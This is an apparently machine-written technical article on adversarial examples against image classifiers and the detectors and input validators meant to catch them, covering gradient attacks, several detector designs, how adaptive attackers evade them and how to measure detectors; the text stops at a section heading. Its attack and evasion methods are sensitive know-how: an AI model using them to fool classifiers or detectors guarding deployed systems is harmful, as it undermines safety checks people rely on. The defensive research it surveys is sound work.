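# Adversarial input detectors and input validators: what they measure and why they fail as a general defence

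## What adversarial inputs, detectors and input validators are

An adversarial input detector is a test that runs beside a machine-learning model to catch inputs that someone has altered to make the model err. It accepts or rejects each input before anything acts on the model's answer. An input validator checks at run time whether an input is of a kind the model handles reliably, even if nobody has tampered with it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where attacks are easy to define and measure. Many detectors that do well against attackers who are unaware of them do badly against attackers who know how they work, and so far none serves as a general defence.

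### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers. For an image x and K possible labels, the layers end in K scores, one per label, which researchers call logits and write Z(x). A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

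People usually read F(x)ᵢ as the network's confidence in label i. The softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so the label with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the classifier outputs that label.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong although the true label has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly, and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed a photograph by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading network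 of the day, changed its answer. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the labels as "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it. Theorists are still working on why this happens, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows.

Whether an input has changed only "slightly" depends on the measure of distance. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the greatest distance the attacker may move the input. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an L∞ budget of 8 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 levels.

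Goodfellow (2018) says in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the budget exists to let testers reuse the original image's label, rather than to keep changes invisible. If no permitted change can alter what the image really shows, a tester need not pay someone to label every altered copy. Some distance measures suit this purpose better than others. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small greyscale images. In L2, a 4 and a 9 were only 2.83 apart, while a 4 with random noise over it was 4.8 from the clean version of the same 4. An L2 budget large enough to allow the noisy 4 would therefore also allow a change of digit. In L∞, the noisy 4 was closer to the clean one, at 0.3, than the nearest different digit was, at 0.76.

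Goodfellow also prefers a wider definition, which includes any input designed to cause a mistake and doesn't require an original image. One example is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material". Detector research mostly uses the narrow definition, partly because it is much easier to test, but real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to it.

### How attackers find them

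Training a network involves a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse, and a calculation of how the loss would change with each of the network's weights. An attacker can run the same calculation with the roles swapped, holding the weights fixed and working out how the loss changes with each pixel. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss L for the true label y:

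x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

A linear model shows why such small changes are enough. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If there are n pixels and the weights have average size m, then shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by εmn. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the change in the score grows with n. An MNIST digit has 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784, and ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 moves the score by 196m. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this shift to a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and the error rose to 99%. Random noise of the same size does far less because its effects in different pixels tend to cancel.

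The fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack that computes one gradient and assumes it holds over the whole distance. Real networks are only roughly linear, so the best direction can change along the way. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each small step and clips the result whenever it leaves the budget. It needs one gradient calculation per step and usually does more damage. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that one such method, projected gradient descent, is about the strongest attack possible by following gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for a given image clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence, though it doesn't rule out a rare worse point that can't be found by following gradients.

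Iterative attacks can succeed far more often than one-step attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested both on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. One-step attacks raised a network's error rate to between 63% and 69%. An iterative attack that aimed for the label the network rated least likely succeeded more than 99% of the time. They then used adversarial training, which meant training a network on one-step adversarial examples with their correct labels. At a budget of 8 levels, this network correctly labelled 74.5% of fresh one-step examples but only 3.0% of iterative ones.

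The network had learned, at least in part, to recognise a pattern specific to one attack method. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that some of their networks scored higher on one-step examples than on untouched images. Their explanation is that a one-step change computed from the true label is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it. The same regularity makes one-step attacks easy to detect, so catching them is weak evidence that a detector is good.

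Some attacks instead look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses an attack of this kind against detectors. The attack minimises the squared L2 distance plus a constant c times a second term, which compares the logit of the chosen label with the highest of the other logits. It uses logits because probabilities range over several orders of magnitude, and no single value of c would work for them. Another setting makes the attack continue until the chosen label's logit exceeds the others by a given margin, so that the network is confident in the wrong label.

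### Making the model robust, or checking the input

*Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) sorts the known defences into training methods, changes of architecture, and input validation together with preprocessing. Training methods and new architectures aim to make the model give the right answer on an altered input. Validation leaves the model unchanged and inspects its inputs. The paper's running example is a picture of a stop sign with a small perturbation that makes a network read it as a yield sign. A robust model would still read "stop", while a validator would prevent the picture, or the network's answer to it, from affecting the car's brakes.

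The same article offers a simple validator that checks for patterns the physics of light and lenses rules out in real camera images, such as neighbouring pixels with exceptionally high contrast. The three authors cautioned that such checks depend heavily on the domain and the surroundings, and they were unsure whether the checks give broad protection or only make the attacker work harder.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the manual for a broad software library of attacks and defences, groups defences slightly differently. It splits them into model hardening and run-time detection, and puts preprocessing under hardening. This grouping has some merit, because a system that blurs or compresses its inputs still answers every one, while a system with a detector may decline to answer.

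Many researchers took up that option in 2016 and 2017, mainly because attempts to classify altered inputs correctly were going badly. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities to smooth its responses, looked strong until Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016. Kurakin and colleagues tried adversarial training with iterative attacks on ImageNet and gained nothing from it. Even the network that Mądry and colleagues presented as a large advance in June 2017 classified only 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under their strongest attack. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ordinary networks of the time scored above 90% on its unaltered images.

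Detecting an adversarial input seemed easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector only has to recognise that something is wrong with the altered image, not work out what it shows. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues at Bosch, 2017) pointed out that no effective counter to the newest attacks was known, but that an alarm alone would be useful to a partly autonomous system. The system could switch off its autonomy, call for a human and warn that someone might be manipulating it. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection schemes they counted in seven papers from about a year.

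### Four things a detector might look for

Papers on detectors and validators do not all try to catch the same thing. At least four targets are in use:

- Tampering: someone altered the input in order to cause an error.
- Unfamiliar data: the input is unlike the data the model learned from, as when a classifier for cats and dogs receives a frog. Researchers call this out-of-distribution data.
- Corrupted data: rain, glare, blur or a failing sensor has degraded the input, though it still has a right label.
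- The model's own errors: the answer is wrong, for whatever reason.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues for separating the detection of unfamiliar data from the detection of model errors. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the truth, the model's scope is the set of inputs where f(x) = Ω(x), and a perfect error monitor rejects every input outside it. Changing the model changes its scope, and therefore the perfect error monitor. A perfect monitor for unfamiliar data depends only on the training data, so it stays the same whichever model is used. The two monitors could agree only if a model were right on every input that resembles its training data and wrong on every other input, which is not true of any real model.

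An experiment with brightened CIFAR-10 images shows that the inputs a network gets wrong are not always unfamiliar or corrupted ones. The network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. At the highest setting the network still recognised a washed-out cat, so a monitor that rejected the image as corrupted would have discarded a correct answer. The network also mislabelled an unaltered frog from the ordinary test set, which a monitor for unfamiliar or corrupted data would have had no reason to reject. It is also unclear where unfamiliarity begins, because the images have plainly shifted at a brightness factor of 2 but the network still classifies about 80% of them correctly.

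Even training images can lie outside a model's scope. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that a trained classifier often gets some of its training images wrong. A monitor that treats the whole training set as safe therefore learns to accept some errors.

Adversarial tampering also differs from ordinary corruption, and the damage a person can see in an image is a poor guide to whether a network will classify it correctly. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes to the same kind of digits, with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread, reduced accuracy to zero.

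Tampering often fails to cause an error. In the ImageNet experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, about a third of the images altered by a one-step attack still got their correct label. Flagging these images is correct for a tampering detector but a false alarm for an error monitor. An operator who wants to know that an attack is under way would want these alarms, but one who only wants to stop the system from acting on wrong answers would not.

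Guérin and colleagues then tested six monitors on 27 sets of novel, corrupted and attacked images, using two network designs. They concluded that very good scores at spotting unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety and do not reliably identify the monitor that best catches errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes the similar complaint that many papers name failure detection as their purpose but then grade their methods on an "outlier" label unrelated to the classifier's failures.

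*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into a scheme for validators and applies it to a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. One kind of monitor checks that operating conditions such as position and weather match what the designers specified. Another looks for data unlike the training set, and a third looks for signs, in the network's inner workings or outputs, that this model is about to fail. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), which covers the same landing problem, explains why the third kind is needed. An image can look valid and produce a numerically confident answer even though the network never picked up the features that the answer should rest on.

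### What the attacker knows

Any claim about a detector needs to specify the attacker. Carlini and Wagner, following earlier work on the security of machine learning, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge.

An attacker with no knowledge of the detector attacks only the classifier. This is a fixed attack, and Metzen and colleagues call the attacker static. An attacker with full knowledge has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and looks for an input that fools both. This is an informed attack. Most papers call it adaptive, and Metzen and colleagues call the attacker dynamic. An attacker with partial knowledge knows that a detector is in place and knows its training method, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

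An attacker with only partial knowledge can often still fool a detector, because adversarial examples transfer between models. An input that fools one model often fools another that does the same task, even if the two learned from different data. The attacker can train a substitute detector, find inputs that fool it, and send those inputs to the real one.

These levels describe what the attacker knows about the *detector*, whereas the terms white-box and black-box usually describe access to the classifier. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, even an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists has complete access to the classifier. Metzen and colleagues stress that full knowledge of a detector is a strong assumption, because a system has to show users the classifier's output but can hide the detector's output.

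The levels also save work in testing. If a fixed attack gets past a detector, there is no need to try the others, and if a well-made informed attack fails, an attacker with less knowledge should fail too. Goodfellow argues that the outcome depends on who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, but defence becomes extremely difficult when the defender moves first, as anyone who deploys a detector does, and the attacker can study the result.

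### Measuring a detector

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots detection rate against false alarm rate across all thresholds. The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so a detector no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

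These figures describe only the detector. Users care about the whole system, which is measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under *every* change within the budget. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines the equivalent measure for a system that can reject inputs. The system succeeds on an input if it labels the unaltered version correctly and, for every change within the budget, either labels the altered version correctly or rejects it. Rejecting the unaltered version counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would score 100%.

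Suppose a classifier labels 92 of 100 test images correctly, and a detector wrongly rejects 4 of those 92 when they are unaltered, leaving 88 that the system still answers correctly. For 45 of the images, no change within the budget produces a wrong label, so robust accuracy is 45%. If, for 70 of the 88, every change within the budget that produces a wrong label also triggers the detector, robust accuracy with detection is 70%. In practice nobody can try every change, so a tester runs the strongest attack available and reports the accuracy that remains. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out that testing therefore gives a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failure, while security requires an upper bound.

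A single accuracy figure for a detector leaves out most of this. The figure depends on the mix of inputs. Metzen and colleagues paired every ordinary image with an adversarial version, so guessing would score 50%. If only one input in a hundred were adversarial, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. The figure depends even more on the attack. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Metzen and colleagues' detector, it caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against their own stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. They aimed that attack only at the classifier and did not try to evade the detector.

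A detector's performance also depends on the images it is tested on. Two other detectors caught about 98% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial MNIST digits. Their designers had made no claims about CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of adversarial images meant also flagging 40% of ordinary ones.

The area under the curve does not depend on the mix of adversarial and ordinary inputs or on the choice of threshold, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A detector that scores half of all adversarial inputs above every ordinary input, and cannot tell the other half from ordinary ones, has an area of 0.75. So does a detector that scores every adversarial input above the lower half of ordinary inputs but cannot tell adversarial inputs from the upper half. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on 1% of ordinary inputs, the first detector catches about 50% of attacks and the second catches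 2%. Someone also has to set the threshold before the attacks arrive, and a threshold tuned on the same attack used in the test will overstate the detector's performance.

Another weakness of detection rates and areas is that they count only the adversarial inputs that one particular attack produced. An attacker needs only one altered version of an image to get through and, as Goodfellow notes, can then send it repeatedly. A detector may flag 99% of the altered images in a test set even though every original has an altered version that it would miss, in which case its robust accuracy with detection is zero.

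## Choosing a signal from the input or from how stable the prediction is

Most early detectors scored either the input itself or the stability of the prediction. Those that score the input assume that an altered image no longer resembles ordinary data. Those that score stability disturb the input or the network slightly and measure how much the prediction changes, assuming that an adversarial example is tuned too precisely to survive small changes. Nearly all the results that made these detectors look promising came from fixed attacks, which were not adapted to evade the detector.

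Scoring the input has a counterpart for text, perplexity, which measures how improbable a passage is under a language model.

### Principal components and the border of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, scored images with principal component analysis. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, so it can be treated as a point in 784-dimensional space. The analysis finds the direction along which the training images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on through all 784. Each image then has one coefficient per direction. The variance is spread very unevenly across these directions. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) shows that for CIFAR-10 images, the first few of the 3,072 directions account for most of the variance.

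Hendrycks and Gimpel then "whitened" the coefficients, dividing each one by its standard deviation over the training images. If x is the image minus the average image, U holds the directions and Σ holds the variances, the whitened image is Σ^(−1/2)Uᵀx. In ordinary images, every whitened coefficient should have a spread of about 1. In adversarial images the late coefficients varied far more, so they used the variance of those coefficients as their only score, starting at the 700th coefficient for MNIST, the 2,500th for CIFAR-10 and the 10,000th for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

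They reported the area under the ROC curve rather than fixing a threshold. The area was 1.00 on all three datasets against one-step attacks. Against iterative attacks, it was 1.00 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, every one-step adversarial digit scored more than ten billion standard deviations from the average clean digit.

Carlini and Wagner investigated what caused the gap of ten billion standard deviations. They first reproduced the effect with their own attack. Clean and adversarial digits had similar coefficients on the early principal components and very different ones on the late components. They traced this difference to the border pixels in MNIST. Each digit is centred in a larger frame of 28 by 28 pixels, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero. The components are ordered from most to least variance, so the last ones consist almost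 entirely of border pixels. The last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. A typical attack alters pixels all over the image and leaves faint grey values on the border, where real digits have none.

Whitening greatly magnifies this because it divides those small values by a standard deviation close to zero. That probably produced the ten billion, since Hendrycks and Gimpel's score for MNIST used the last 85 coefficients, 74 of which are nearly constant.

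Carlini and Wagner repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, and found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images. The detector had been measuring whether the border of an MNIST image was blank, and an attacker can keep it blank by leaving those pixels unchanged.

Hendrycks and Gimpel probably got better CIFAR-10 scores largely because of the attacks they used. Their one-step attack moved every pixel by 10 levels out of 255, an L2 distance of about 2.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average distance of only about 0.17 to get a chosen wrong label from an undefended CIFAR-10 network. A large, regular change is easier to see in the late components than a small one.

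A detector can exploit quirks of the attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a detector that used only the softmax output. It worked because many attacks stop once the wrong label reaches a probability of about 50%, while the predicted label on a clean image usually has a higher probability. The detector therefore depends on the attack's stopping rule, and Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that an attacker could get around it.

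A score that separates one set of clean images from one set of adversarial images may reflect any difference between the two sets. A builder can check for this by tracing the score back to the pixels that drive it, trying a second dataset, or making harmless changes about as large as the adversarial ones, such as adding faint random noise to the border of clean digits. If the detector flags the harmlessly changed images as often as the adversarial ones, it is not detecting anything specific to attacks.

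### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into an internal code and then rebuilds the input from the code. One that has trained only on handwritten digits should rebuild digits well and most other things badly. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used this to make a detector that needs no adversarial examples for training. Its score is the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖ₚ

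where AE(x) is the rebuilt image and p is 1 or 2. With p = 1 the score adds up the errors over all pixels equally, while p = 2 gives more weight to the largest ones. To set the threshold, Meng and Chen ran the detector on ordinary images held back from training and allowed a fixed false alarm rate, 0.1% per detector on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

Some adversarial images have a small reconstruction error, so for CIFAR-10 they added a score that uses the classifier as well. It compares the classifier's probabilities for the original image, P, with those for the rebuilt image, Q, through the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

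JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. JSD is zero when P and Q match. A confident network often gives both images a probability close to 1 for the same label, so JSD is nearly zero. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits by 10 or 40 before the softmax. This spreads out the probabilities and makes smaller differences detectable.

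MagNet also repairs images. If an input passes the detectors, the classifier receives the rebuilt version instead of the original. In the published figures, an adversarial image counts as a success if MagNet either rejects it or labels it correctly, so these are not detection rates. Against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, MagNet succeeded on 99.5% of MNIST images and 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images. Its worst results over ten attack settings were 92.0% on MNIST and 76.3% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST, and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

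Detection and repair work best on different adversarial images. An attack that aims for high confidence in the wrong label has to change the image more, which increases the reconstruction error, so the detectors catch it. A low-confidence adversarial image often gets past the detectors, but reconstructing it tends to restore the right label. On CIFAR-10, the defence's success rate dipped at confidence levels between these two but stayed above 80% at every level Meng and Chen tried.

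Some of these scores are high partly because the attacks were weak. In six of the ten MNIST settings, the undefended classifier still got between 72% and 97% of the attacked images right, which left MagNet little to correct. The choice of attack mattered even when the attacker did not know about MagNet. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) recounts that MagNet was less effective against an attack that keeps the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels (the L1 distance) small.

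### Two-sample tests, which judge a batch

A statistician's way to tell whether adversarial inputs differ from ordinary data is to collect some of each and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, did this with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. With the Gaussian kernel they used, k is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For ordinary inputs x and x′ and suspect inputs y and y′, the squared discrepancy is

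MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for the average. The first two terms measure how alike the members of each set are, and the last measures how alike the two sets are. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel.

Small samples from the same source differ a little by chance, so the test requires an estimate of how large MMD gets by chance alone. Grosse and colleagues estimated this by resampling the data 10,000 times. They raised an alarm if samples from the same source would differ by at least the observed amount less than 5% of the time.

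They tried the test on MNIST, the DREBIN set of Android apps and a small medical dataset. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given sample size if the test flagged it in all 200 repetitions. For most combinations of attack and model, 50 adversarial inputs were enough. Detecting an attack on linear classifiers took only 10, while detecting one that changed about 20 pixels per digit took 100. An attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average escaped detection even with 500.

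The test cannot classify a single input, because a distribution is a property of a collection. The term E[k(y, y′)] in the formula is an average over pairs of suspect inputs, and one input makes no pairs. Without that term, the test measures only how far the input lies from the reference data, which is an ordinary outlier score. Grosse and colleagues tried the test with a single input, along with several simple outlier detectors, and found that many of these methods could not handle so many dimensions. An alarm on a batch also doesn't identify which inputs to reject. It is more useful for detecting a campaign, a period in which adversarial inputs make up a large share of what the model receives.

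A detector can also raise an alarm when there is no attack. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.105 between ordinary training and test digits, 0.281 after a mild one-step attack, and 0.306 after simply mirroring the digits. The Android data had a quirk like MNIST's blank border. Its features are all 0 or 1, because an app either does something or doesn't, but some of the attacks set features to fractions. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that this made those attacks easy to spot.

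The signal disappeared under a stronger fixed attack. Carlini and Wagner ran the test on 100 of their adversarial MNIST digits, and it did not detect them. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that the test had failed because of how people used it. They replaced the Gaussian kernel, which compares images too crudely, with one that a neural network learns, and tuned it to make the test as sensitive as possible. They also changed the resampling method to account for dependence between adversarial images. With these changes, the test distinguished adversarial data from natural data.

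### USAD

Even improved MMD tests need large batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that one such test flagged 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and only 59% of batches of 20. They attribute this to MMD responding mostly to a shift in the average, whereas attacks often change how widely the data spreads. Their detector, released in June 2026, measures the spread directly. It is a two-sample test on the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer instead of the images' pixels.

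USAD combines two statistics. The first, variance discrepancy, is the squared difference between the spread V of the reference images and that of the incoming batch. V is the average similarity of a set's members to themselves minus their average similarity to one another. With a Gaussian kernel, an image's similarity to itself is always 1, so V is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. It is close to 0 for a tight cluster and larger for a scattered one.

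The other statistic is based on how each image responds to noise. USAD makes several copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and records in a covariance matrix how the activations vary from copy to copy. It then applies the MMD formula to these matrices instead of the images. Zhou and colleagues expected adversarial images to respond less steadily because they tend to lie near a decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes.

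USAD merges the two numbers into one score. It uses clean batches to estimate how much they overlap, so that it does not count the same evidence twice. To set the threshold, it pools the reference images with the incoming batch, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes the score for each split. It raises an alarm if the real score exceeds 95% of the scores from the random splits. This guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% per batch, as long as ordinary inputs come from the same distribution as the reference set.

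Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against five standard attacks. With batches of 50 adversarial images, it caught essentially all of them once the perturbation budget reached 4 levels out of 255. At that budget, it did as well with batches of only 10 CIFAR-10 images altered by projected gradient descent, while the best competing test caught 75%.

Those batches contained only adversarial images. USAD raised an alarm 90% of the time when 40% of a batch of 50 was adversarial, but only 35% of the time when 20% was. Variance discrepancy alone had a 78% detection rate at 20%, so combining the statistics made the detector worse at finding a few adversarial images among many ordinary ones. As with any test of this kind, a harmless shift in the incoming data can also trigger an alarm. With a false alarm rate of 5% per batch, a service that checked a million ordinary images a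 day in batches of 50 would run 20,000 tests and could get 1,000 false alarms.

### Blurring and squeezing the image

Detectors based on stability can judge inputs one at a time. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* proposes making several slightly perturbed copies of the image and raising an alarm if any copy gets a different label. A change of label suggests that the image is near a decision boundary, which is where attacks that make the smallest possible change tend to leave images.

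Blurring is one of the easiest ways to perturb an image. Xin Li and Fuxin Li proposed in 2016 to replace each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it before classification, though they called the idea overly simplistic. Carlini and Wagner found that, after this blur, the network no longer mislabelled 80% of their low-confidence adversarial examples. The attack had to make changes three times as large to fool the network despite the blur. Blurring used this way only tries to correct the network's answer, whereas a detector compares the answers before and after blurring.

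Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector on that comparison. They used three "squeezers", each of which throws away detail that a classifier shouldn't need:

- Reducing the bit depth rounds each colour value to fewer levels. With one bit, every pixel in a grey image becomes black or white.
- A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated specks but keeps edges.
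- Non-local smoothing averages patches of the image that look alike, even if they are far apart.

If F(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities for image x, and s(x) is the squeezed image, the score is the L1 distance between the two lists:

score = Σᵢ |F(x)ᵢ − F(s(x))ᵢ|

The score runs from 0, when squeezing leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, to 2, when it moves all the probability to other labels. Different squeezers undo different attacks, so the detector runs several and keeps the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary images, so that no more than 5% of them scored above it.

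In this example, a classifier can label a photograph only as a cat, dog or frog. The probabilities are invented, but the threshold of 1.14 is close to the one Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. All three photographs show a cat, and someone has altered the second and third.

| Photograph | Probabilities before (cat, dog, frog) | After the median filter | L1 distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
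| Ordinary | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.71, 0.24, 0.05 | 0.19 + 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.38 | accept |
| Altered, confident | 0.05, 0.92, 0.03 | 0.81, 0.15, 0.04 | 0.76 + 0.77 + 0.01 = 1.54 | reject |
| Altered, less confident | 0.38, 0.60, 0.02 | 0.85, 0.13, 0.02 | 0.47 + 0.47 + 0.00 = 0.94 | accept |

Suppose the detector also reduces the bit depth, and the second photograph scores 0.32 on that test. The detector uses the higher score, 1.54, so it still rejects the image. It accepts the third photograph as "dog", even though the filter changed the label back to "cat". A score of 1.14 means that 57% of the probability has moved between labels, and a much smaller shift can change the label. The rule in *Efficient detection of adversarial images* would have rejected this photograph, but it would also reject every ordinary image whose label changes under the filter.

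Colour photographs are harder for this detector than handwritten digits, as the thresholds show. On MNIST, Xu and colleagues could set the threshold at 0.0029 because squeezing hardly affects the classifier's predictions on ordinary digits. For a similar false alarm rate, they needed thresholds of 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet. The detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false alarms on 4%, 5% and 8% of ordinary images respectively.

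Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack. One-bit squeezing on MNIST undid every example from Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, because rounding removes small changes to nearly black or nearly white pixels. It undid none from their L0 attack, which changes a few pixels by a lot, but the median filter helped against that attack. On CIFAR-10 the full detector caught at least 98% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attacks but only 21% from the one-step attack, which most other detectors catch easily. Xu and colleagues suspected that the one-step changes were too large for gentle squeezing to remove.

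They also picked the combination of squeezers that did best against the attacks in the study, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic, even though they set the thresholds using ordinary images. The detector flagged only 20% to 25% of altered images that the classifier still labelled correctly, so it is less reliable at catching tampering that doesn't cause an error.

In a comparison at equal, strict false alarm rates (0.4% on MNIST and 1.3% on CIFAR-10), MagNet's detectors caught 96% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, while feature squeezing caught 79%. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing did better, catching 62% to MagNet's 50%. Its headline result on CIFAR-10 was higher, at 85%, because it accepted more false alarms.

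### Disturbing the network, and adding noise

One can also leave the image alone and disturb the network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of a network's units at each step. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, kept it on after training, so that the same image gets a slightly different answer each time. If Fᵣ(x) is the list of probabilities on run r, and there are L runs, the uncertainty is

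U(x) = (1/L) Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σᵣ Fᵣ(x)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This equals the variance of each label's probability over the runs, added up over the labels. If every run gives the same answer, U is 0. If there are two labels and half the runs are certain of one while half are certain of the other, the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.5.

Feinman and colleagues combined the dropout score with one taken from the network's last hidden layer, and in some cases reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.9 or more. They counted images with random noise as ordinary, which guards against a detector that only picks up noise. Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout score by itself with 30 runs per image. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.02 detected 96% of examples from two simple attacks, with under 1% false alarms. When they used their own attack without adapting it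 to the detector, the score detected 75% of examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Unlike most of the ten detectors they studied, it did better on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset. It was also the hardest of the ten for an attacker who knew about it to evade.

Another way to test stability is to add random noise to the input. In *The Odds are Odd* (2019), Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann added noise to an image many times and tracked the gap between the predicted label's logit and each other label's logit. Noise changes these gaps for ordinary images too, so they measured the typical change for each pair of labels on clean data and flagged images with unusually large changes. In an adversarial image, noise tends to raise the true label's logit relative to the wrong one's, so the same measurement can also suggest the correct label.

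USAD's noise statistic does something similar for batches, but it contributes less than variance discrepancy against fixed attacks. Used alone, it caught 49% of batches of 10 CIFAR-10 images altered by projected gradient descent with a budget of 4 levels, while variance discrepancy caught all of them.

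## Choosing a signal from the model's internal activations

An adversarial photograph and its original have almost identical pixel values, so a score computed from the pixels has little difference to measure. The network gives the two images different labels, so the values it computes for them have diverged by its final layer. Many designers therefore moved their detectors to the activations, the numbers that the inner layers compute.

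The later layers also tend to group images by what they show. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, by Feinman and colleagues, describes the images of one class as lying on a thin, tangled surface, or manifold, in pixel space. The layers of the network gradually straighten this surface out. If an attack makes the network call a cat a dog, the cat's activations should move towards those of dogs without landing quite where a real dog's would. A detector could then look for images whose neighbours are wrong for the label the network gave them.

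### A second network that reads the activations

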